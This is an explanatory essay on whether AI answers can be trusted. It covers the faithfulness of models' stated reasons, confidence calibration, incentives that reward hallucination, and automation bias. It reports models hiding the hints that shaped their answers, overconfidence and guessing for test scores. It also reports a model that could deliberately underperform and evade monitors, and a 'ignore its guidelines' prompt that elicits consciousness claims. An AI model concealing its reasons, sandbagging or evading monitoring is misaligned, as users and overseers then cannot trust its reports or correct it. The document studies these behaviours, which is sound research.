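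But the same editors had checked much of the text the chatbot was trained on. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* accepts that a model can inherit the benefit of past corrections, provided that people made them to get the facts right and that their effects survive training. A model trained on a large body of propaganda would also inherit corrections, but towards the party line. The benefit also stops at the end of training, so a model that learned arithmetic with an automatic checker still can't check whether today's sales figure is correct.

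People rely on a friend's remarks without checking each one because similar remarks have turned out to be true. It would be unfair to demand more of a chatbot, so a good tested record on one kind of question can replace a check on each answer. Accepting this brings the view close to reliabilism, at least for simple facts.

Explanations rarely have a record of this kind, because testers need agreed answers to mark against and experts often disagree about causes. Earlier checking is also a weaker guarantee for explanations. Editors and teachers accepted the resonance story about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge because few of them compared it with measurements of how the bridge had moved.

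## Whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

The constructed answer about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge ended with the claim that the model had compared the engineering reports and picked the explanation that fits them best. This claim gives a reader some reason to trust the answer without opening the reports, but only if the model actually made the comparison. By contrast, a reader can use what engineers know about wind to check an argument against resonance, such as that a steady wind doesn't push in a regular rhythm. That argument is just as good even if it played no part in producing the answer.

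A model's stated reasons can therefore be used to support its conclusion or as evidence of how it reached that conclusion. The views described so far depend on the second use to different degrees. Someone who treats AI output as testimony will want to take the model's reasons as they would a colleague's, as an account of what led to the conclusion. Someone who treats the model as an instrument can ignore that account and judge the model by its error rate. If Hicks and colleagues are right, users should expect the model to give whatever reasons sound most convincing. If AI output is an interpretation until someone checks it, the model's account of its reasoning needs checking too.

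An inaccurate account of how a model reached its answer can mislead a user even when every reason in it is sound. Suppose a student is 80% sure of one of two possible answers because her teacher gave it. She mentions this to a model that is right 90% of the time when working alone, and the model agrees with the teacher. If the model reached its answer independently, her odds should rise from 4:1 to 36:1, or about 97%. If it would have agreed with the teacher whatever he had said, she should stay at 80%. The model may offer the same good arguments in both cases, so she can't tell from them which case she is in.

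### Testing an explanation with a hint

A model's explanation of its reasoning is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from whether the reasons are good, so an unfaithful explanation can still contain excellent ones. An answer results from billions of numerical operations, and nobody can compare an explanation with all of them, so researchers usually test for a single influence that they control.

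Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to models that write reasoning traces, inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young gives these as overall rates, though *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25% as a low point for some kinds of hint. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that a trace is faithful.

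Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

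The result is a proportion:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers with an acknowledged hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The experiment used 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints added as text changed the answer 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have consistently higher rates. Since most hints had no effect, the answer changed without acknowledgement in only about one in ten runs with a text hint.

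The third step is imperfect because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. If a model switched to the hinted option for a reason other than the hint, its trace is right not to mention the hint, but the test still counts the omission as unfaithful. The test also checks only one influence at a time, so a trace that mentions the hint may still omit everything else that affected the answer.

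### Mentioning a hint and admitting to using it

A second method of classifying the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It searched for telltale phrases first and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The two methods' results differ most for hints from experts.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
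|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The 43-point gap for the professor hint probably arises because the two methods count different things as an acknowledgement. Suppose a trace mentions the professor's opinion and includes a plan to work the problem out anyway, followed by other reasons for the professor's answer. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and could reasonably find no acknowledgement in the trace that it did. Young did not have people label the traces, so the data can't show which method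 is more accurate.

Young also found a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to treat as a fixed property of a model. Across the studies, models fairly often failed to mention what had influenced them, and the kind of influence mattered a good deal. Young reports another experiment, in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Helpful hints are less of a risk to users, but a user would still be wrong to think that the model had solved the puzzle unaided.

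### Reasoning traces and final answers

Many users read only the final answer, which is usually less informative than the trace. In a rough keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The data don't establish this, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question is often a short justification that leaves out most of the trace. Either way, the justification gives users poor evidence of what produced the answer, even if it is a good argument for that answer.

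A model's reasoning trace may or may not determine its answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting traces short or adding mistakes to them. If corrupting the steps leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on them. How much the answers changed varied from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also mentions a 2026 study of "Reasoning Theater", in which models settled on an answer early and went on generating steps that looked like deliberation.

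*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether a model will disclose a reason planted in its reasoning trace. The inserted text told the model to leave Albert Einstein out of an answer where he would normally appear. One version gave a mild justification, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and another declared a hatred of humans. Planting the reason removes some of the doubt about what caused the omission. According to the title, the traces affected the outputs and the models did not disclose this.

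Reasoning traces may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's trace than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in the trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. The findings weaken the assumption that a trace will contain everything relevant, but they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons when it answers ordinary questions.

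Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without recording it as text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own legibility than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

A trace can be useful without being completely faithful. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, distinguish a trace that mirrors the computation from one that merely correlates with the behaviour a monitor is looking for. Traces that reveal cheating in most cases help a monitor who reads thousands of them, but they are much less help to a user who has one answer and wants to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

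### How a model adds 36 and 59

For a small task, researchers can compare a model's account of its reasoning with a partial record of its computation. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to read, used it to trace how internal features affected one another, and then altered some of those features to test what they had found.

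The model appeared to work along two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these results are enough to identify the sum, because if the estimate narrows it to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation fully justifies the answer of 95, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't describe how the model got there. The model probably learned to add from its training on sums, and learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of carrying.

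The difference matters for predicting what else the model can do. Carrying works the same way for numbers of any length, so a user who believes the description would expect the model to add two 12-digit numbers just as well. The traced method may not extend that far, because a rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to add longer numbers. If a model writes out the carrying steps before giving the sum, however, later tokens can depend on those steps, and the description may be accurate. The case is therefore evidence against explanations that a model gives after an immediate answer, but weaker evidence about worked solutions.

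### Experiments on introspection

A model that misdescribes its arithmetic might still have some access to its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this with experiments first published in 2025. While a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt, which left a pattern representing "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

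Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In the all-caps example, Opus 4.1 reported something unusual before it had written any words it could have inferred the concept from. It may have invented the rest of its description, such as the remark that the thought was "overly intense". Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that the set-up is unlike normal use.

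In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question. When asked about the word afterwards, the model described it as an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from just before the reply, it described the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state, not only on the text of the conversation. The second answer was still false, since Lindsey had inserted the word, so a self-report can depend on an internal state and be wrong about the cause of an output.

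*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the source of this ability in open-weight models. Before the later stages of training, Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The trained version gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one setting. The researchers traced the ability to training on pairs of better and worse answers, and found internal features that produce a "no" unless other features suppress them. When they removed a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of control trials.

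These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". With no false alarms, a "yes" from the trained model is strong evidence of an injection. If an injection is as likely as not beforehand, a "no" lowers its probability only slightly:

$$P(\text{injection}\mid\text{"no"})=\frac{0.892}{0.892+1}\approx 0.47$$

By the same reasoning, a model's denial that a hint affected its answer might be almost worthless as evidence, even if its admissions were reliable. This is only an analogy, because noticing a strange pattern in one's activations is a different task from working out which of many inputs decided an answer, and no experiment described here shows that models can do the latter.

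### When a self-report counts as evidence

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) proposes that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the statement refers to the system that produced it and the reported state helped cause the statement. An old recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, even if the speaker was sincere and it happens to be raining now, because today's weather did not help cause what the speaker said.

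Šekrst tested the conditions on small models' claims about consciousness. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. The phrase "as an AI language model" does not occur in one training collection of 383 billion tokens, but it appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens in curated dialogues used in later training. The training text therefore accounts for the wording of the denials, and there was no evidence that they depended on an inner state. Šekrst concludes that the models' denials are no better evidence than their affirmations.

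The experiments did not concern reasons for answers, but the same conditions apply to such reasons. The sentence in the bridge answer about comparing reports might imitate the way engineers write, in which case its "I" is copied from their writing and does not refer to the model. Even if it does refer to the model, the sentence is evidence of a comparison only if the model would have been less likely to write it without making one. Šekrst's test for this is to change the model's internal state, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the model's report changes. Šekrst accepts that Lindsey's injections pass this test in a narrow domain.

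The causal condition also exposes a weakness in the hint tests. A model that mentioned every hint in its prompt, whether or not the hint affected its answer, would get a perfect score on a simple search for mentions. To rule this out, testers would have to compare how often a model claims to have relied on hints that changed its answer with how often it claims this for hints that didn't. Young classified only cases where the hint changed the answer. A high faithfulness rate therefore shows that a model rarely leaves an influence out of its explanation, but not that its claims of influence are accurate.

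### People also invent reasons

People also confabulate, sincerely giving reasons that were not their real ones. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when asked about position, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

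Shoppers who can't correctly say why they chose a pair of stockings are much like a model that doesn't acknowledge a hint that influenced its answer. The similarity undermines the idea that people always know their own reasons while machines make theirs up. Both kinds of explanation may draw on common ideas about what counts as a sensible reason. The shoppers' failure is a reason to discount their explanations, but it doesn't make a model's explanations more credible.

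The comparison fails in several ways. People's reports about many other states are known to depend on those states. For example, Šekrst points out that people's reports of sensations change in regular ways as a stimulus gets stronger or weaker. For models, the corresponding evidence is the handful of injection experiments. People also sometimes remember deliberating. A juror who compared two witness statements line by line can describe doing so, and other jurors may have watched. A model's user often has only the reason the model states.

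In other respects, a model is easier to investigate than a person. A tester can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and can also alter its activations, whereas nobody can return a shopper to the moment before her choice and rearrange the stockings. A user can run a simple version of this test by asking the question again in a new conversation and leaving out her own opinion. If the answer changes, her opinion may have influenced the first one, whatever reasons the model gave. One repetition is weak evidence, since answers also vary by chance.

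### What lay people believe about self-explanations

There is little evidence about how ordinary users understand these accounts. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, included a question on the subject in a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI, most of whom used generative AI at least several times a week. The participants spent time with one of two interactive tools that show how language models work, and then took a test. One item described a model that answers a question and, when asked why, produces a coherent explanation. Participants had to choose what that explanation is:

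- a faithful trace of the model's internal steps;
- newly generated text that sounds plausible but does not come from a record of those steps;
- a simplified summary of the computation, translated into ordinary language;
- an entry retrieved from an internal log.

The second option is correct. It fits the addition case well, though the introspection experiments suggest that generated text can occasionally reflect an internal state.

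Lincroft and colleagues do not report how many people chose each option, and they gave no test beforehand, so the study can't show what share of lay people believe that models report their actual reasons. They combined the item with one about a model that claims to be 99% sure of a falsehood. In the group that used PatchLens, the new tool, this pair was among the three topics with the lowest scores. Participants also overrated their own understanding most on those three topics, mainly because their self-ratings hardly varied across topics while their scores did.

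## Whether confidence tells correct answers from wrong ones

A model that claims to be 99% sure of a falsehood, like the one in the lay people's test, may really have given the false answer a probability of 99%. It may also have given it 55% and written "99%" because people often write that way. "Confidence" can mean three different things here:

- the probability that the model assigns to its answer;
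- the confidence that its words express;
- the confidence that a reader takes from those words.

In the constructed bridge answer, a model might give "resonance" a probability of 55% and "flutter" 40%, but write "The cause was resonance" without a hedge. A reader could then be 95% sure that the cause was resonance.

Users rarely see the model's probability, but researchers can often obtain it. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. For a short-answer question, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "true". The probability of a whole sentence is less useful, because a model can give one fact a high probability but split that probability among many wordings.

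### Calibration and discrimination

A source is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. To measure how far a source falls short, testers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

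Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An invented example with 100 answers needs only two bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 40 | 60% | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
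| Higher confidence | 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% | 15 points |

$$\text{ECE}=0.4\times 0.05+0.6\times 0.15=0.11$$

This source's confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 points on average. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident source could get the same figure. Here the source is overconfident in both bins.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The source in the table has 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which make 2,211 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the right answer has higher confidence in 810 pairs and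 ties in 1,071, so the AUC is about 0.61.

A source can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one source gets 70 out of 100 answers right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another source also gets 70 right, but assigns 99% confidence to each right answer and 81% to each wrong one. Its AUC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.25.

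The badly calibrated source is far more useful because a user who noticed the pattern could reject every answer marked 81%. A conversion table based on past results can correct poor calibration, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same confidence score. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration to someone deciding whether to believe a single answer.

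### The confidence that models state

Models tend to be fairly well calibrated after their first stage of training, on large amounts of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model gave some group of likely texts too little probability overall, scaling up that group's probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, the later training on feedback. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues that also links overconfidence to training on rewards.

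The confidence that models state in words seems to be a worse guide to whether an answer is correct. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercially available models, like people, are overconfident on average. Models that write reasoning traces gave more finely graded estimates.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear separation between the confidence models gave to their right answers and to their wrong ones. This is a more serious problem than overconfidence alone, which would be fairly easy to correct for. Models were also consistently more confident in their own answers than in answers from the user. For one cluster of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0% when the user had supplied the answer and up to 60% when it was their own. So a model can have information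 that counts against an answer and still express confidence in it.

The "seventeen-year-old" study tested six leading models in 2026 to see whether they were more confident when they guessed a writer's age correctly. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed considerably between models, so high confidence was better evidence of which model had written the answer than of whether the answer was correct. But guessing a writer's age is an unusual task, and the result may not apply to questions about dates or medicines.

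### Measuring how much a model's answers vary

Another approach ignores what a model writes about its confidence and looks at whether it gives the same answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, noticed that a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, though the instructions were identical. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Their method has three steps:

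1. Ask the same question several times (they used ten) and let the model's random sampling vary the answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model judges this.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The spread is the semantic entropy. In the simpler version, $p_c$ is the share of answers that fall in group $c$:

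$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if eight give one date and two give another, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. The fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Averaged over all combinations of model and question set, its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.69 for measuring the spread over exact wordings. The method therefore extracted more information about the models' errors than asking them directly did. However, the grouping step can fail. For example, when a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated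 this as disagreement and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

The method cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. A model trained mainly on old physics textbooks might give resonance as the cause of the bridge's collapse ten times out of ten. The entropy would then be zero even though the answer was wrong.

Entropy can also mislead when the answer is an explanation. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* warns that a model can produce text with low entropy and high confidence that fails as an explanation. Conversely, if a model explains the First World War by German policy in one answer and by the alliance system in another, the entropy is high, but both answers may be defensible. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims and test each one, which worked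 on 150 claims from short biographies that GPT-4 had written. However, splitting up an explanation discards the way its claims fit together, which is often what historians disagree about.

### Why training and tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation for such errors has two parts, one for each stage of training.

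The first part compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Testers can use any model that writes to sort as well, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, provided there are many more plausible falsehoods than truths. Birthdays meet this condition because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. There is also no pattern that lets a model work out the right date.

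The rate of such errors depends on how many facts appear too rarely in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't give that reply more often because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined,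 nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but a fair answer containing a hallucination could still score higher.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only if this expression is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ turns that condition into $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The effect on a model that is 60% sure looks like this:

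| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for a wrong answer at a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* also gives 3.

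The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and a version of the argument appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from the tests. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that tests don't cause hallucinations directly. They influence which models developers build and release, but a developer can train with penalties that the public tests lack. Penalties are also of limited use for a model whose confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because it will withhold both at about the same rate.

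### Wrong answers and refusals in 2026

One widely used test, AA-Omniscience, already penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares language models, introduced it with 6,000 questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. The test awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining to answer, which is the scheme above with a threshold of 50%. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.

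Scores have risen quickly. When the company introduced the test, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 13, and four of 40 models were then above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led at the start of November 2026 with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, though it answered the largest share of questions correctly (68%).

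The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Claude Fable 5.1's two scores suggest that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. The approximate comparison below is worked backwards from the published figures.

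| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or declined | 37% | 10% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 93% | 76% |

For a user who has just received an answer, the last row is the most useful. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but a definite answer from Gemini 4 Carbon was much more likely to be right. The difference was larger still for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On the earlier set of questions it had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score of 20 implies that it got about 37% wrong, or roughly 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Ranking by accuracy alone would have put it first, and Kalai and colleagues criticise the incentive that such rankings create.

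A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that could presumably answer few of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three models by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

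All these questions have short, settled answers, and results vary by subject. If a model declines to guess a date, that is only weak evidence that it would express uncertainty when explaining a bridge collapse whose cause is disputed.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

Even good internal estimates help a model's users only if the estimates reach them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether they do with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

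GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and expressed certainty. The table compares the models' internal probabilities with the participants' estimates. Its "matched" columns come from the second experiment and use only explanations whose wording fitted the model's probability.

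| | Calibration error: model | Readers, default | Readers, matched | AUC: model | Readers, default | Readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the default explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities did much better. The gap in calibration varied more by question type. It was large for the multiple-choice questions, where readers mostly overestimated the models, but small for trivia. Readers who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

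The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimates. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which brought in many hard ones. The small version of GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. But the selection can't fully explain the overestimates, because PaLM2 got about the same share right on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

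Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length. Across all three models, their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and phrase, which Steyvers and colleagues interpret as moderate evidence of no effect. They suggest that readers used length as a rough sign of quality, and cite similar findings that longer peer reviews seem more persuasive even when they contain no more information.

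Wording also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". Matching these phrases to the model's internal probability narrowed both gaps. However, no participant used a system that did this; the researchers simulated it afterwards by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase happened to fit. They also chose the cut-off points between phrases to give good results on the same data, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with the default explanations. Another 81 participants, who saw default explanations rewritten to sound more or less certain, showed a similar improvement.

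GPT-3.5's reasons for doubt were sometimes nonsense. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the right answer is that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain why it was unsure of this answer, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. An expression of doubt can therefore be a useful warning even if the reason given for it is false.

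Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers either, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them which one was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside the laboratory, a reader warned that an answer is doubtful could look up the correct one.

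Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why default explanations sound too sure. People who rate explanations during training may prefer longer, more detailed ones, which would teach models to write overly convincing text. Or a model that has already written an answer may then produce whatever text best supports it. The later finding that models favour their own answers over a user's fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

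The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones may hedge differently by default. Moore's study and the work on overconfidence in models' own responses are more recent, but they measured models, not readers. No one appears to have repeated the reader experiments with current models. The effect of length is perhaps the most likely to persist, because it depends more on readers' habits than on any particular model.

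## Automation bias and how often people follow wrong advice

The readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues usually chose the model's answer on multiple-choice questions, although they could barely tell when it was right. Psychologists had seen similar behaviour in aircraft cockpits decades earlier. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called it automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. This tendency does visible damage only when the advice is wrong, so most experiments on it include machine errors.

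### From cockpits to clinics

Mosier and Skitka described two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine didn't report, and an error of commission by following the machine's advice even though other available information shows it is wrong. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both with students who watched gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a usually accurate computer aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate.

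Professional pilots made the same mistakes in a simulator study published in 1998. An automated system gave a false warning of an engine fire, and every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered a confirming sign that had not been there.

A reader of the constructed bridge answer could make either kind of error. An engineering student who knows that a steady wind doesn't push in a regular rhythm, but still accepts resonance as the explanation, makes an error of commission. A reader who never looks for a dispute among experts, because the answer doesn't mention one, makes an error of omission. Studies of chatbots nearly always measure commission, because accepted wrong answers are much easier to count than questions people never thought to ask.

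Similar research took place in process control, the running of industrial plants. In a 1992 study, John Lee and Neville Moray had people operate a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or with automatic controls. Their work suggested that operators choose automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting automation that would help "disuse". Disuse often follows false alarms, as when an operator mutes a warning that has repeatedly gone off for nothing.

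In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained over-reliance in terms of attention. When people have several tasks, they check the automated one less often, and the more reliable the machine is, the less worthwhile checking seems. They may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. The review found over-reliance in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it.

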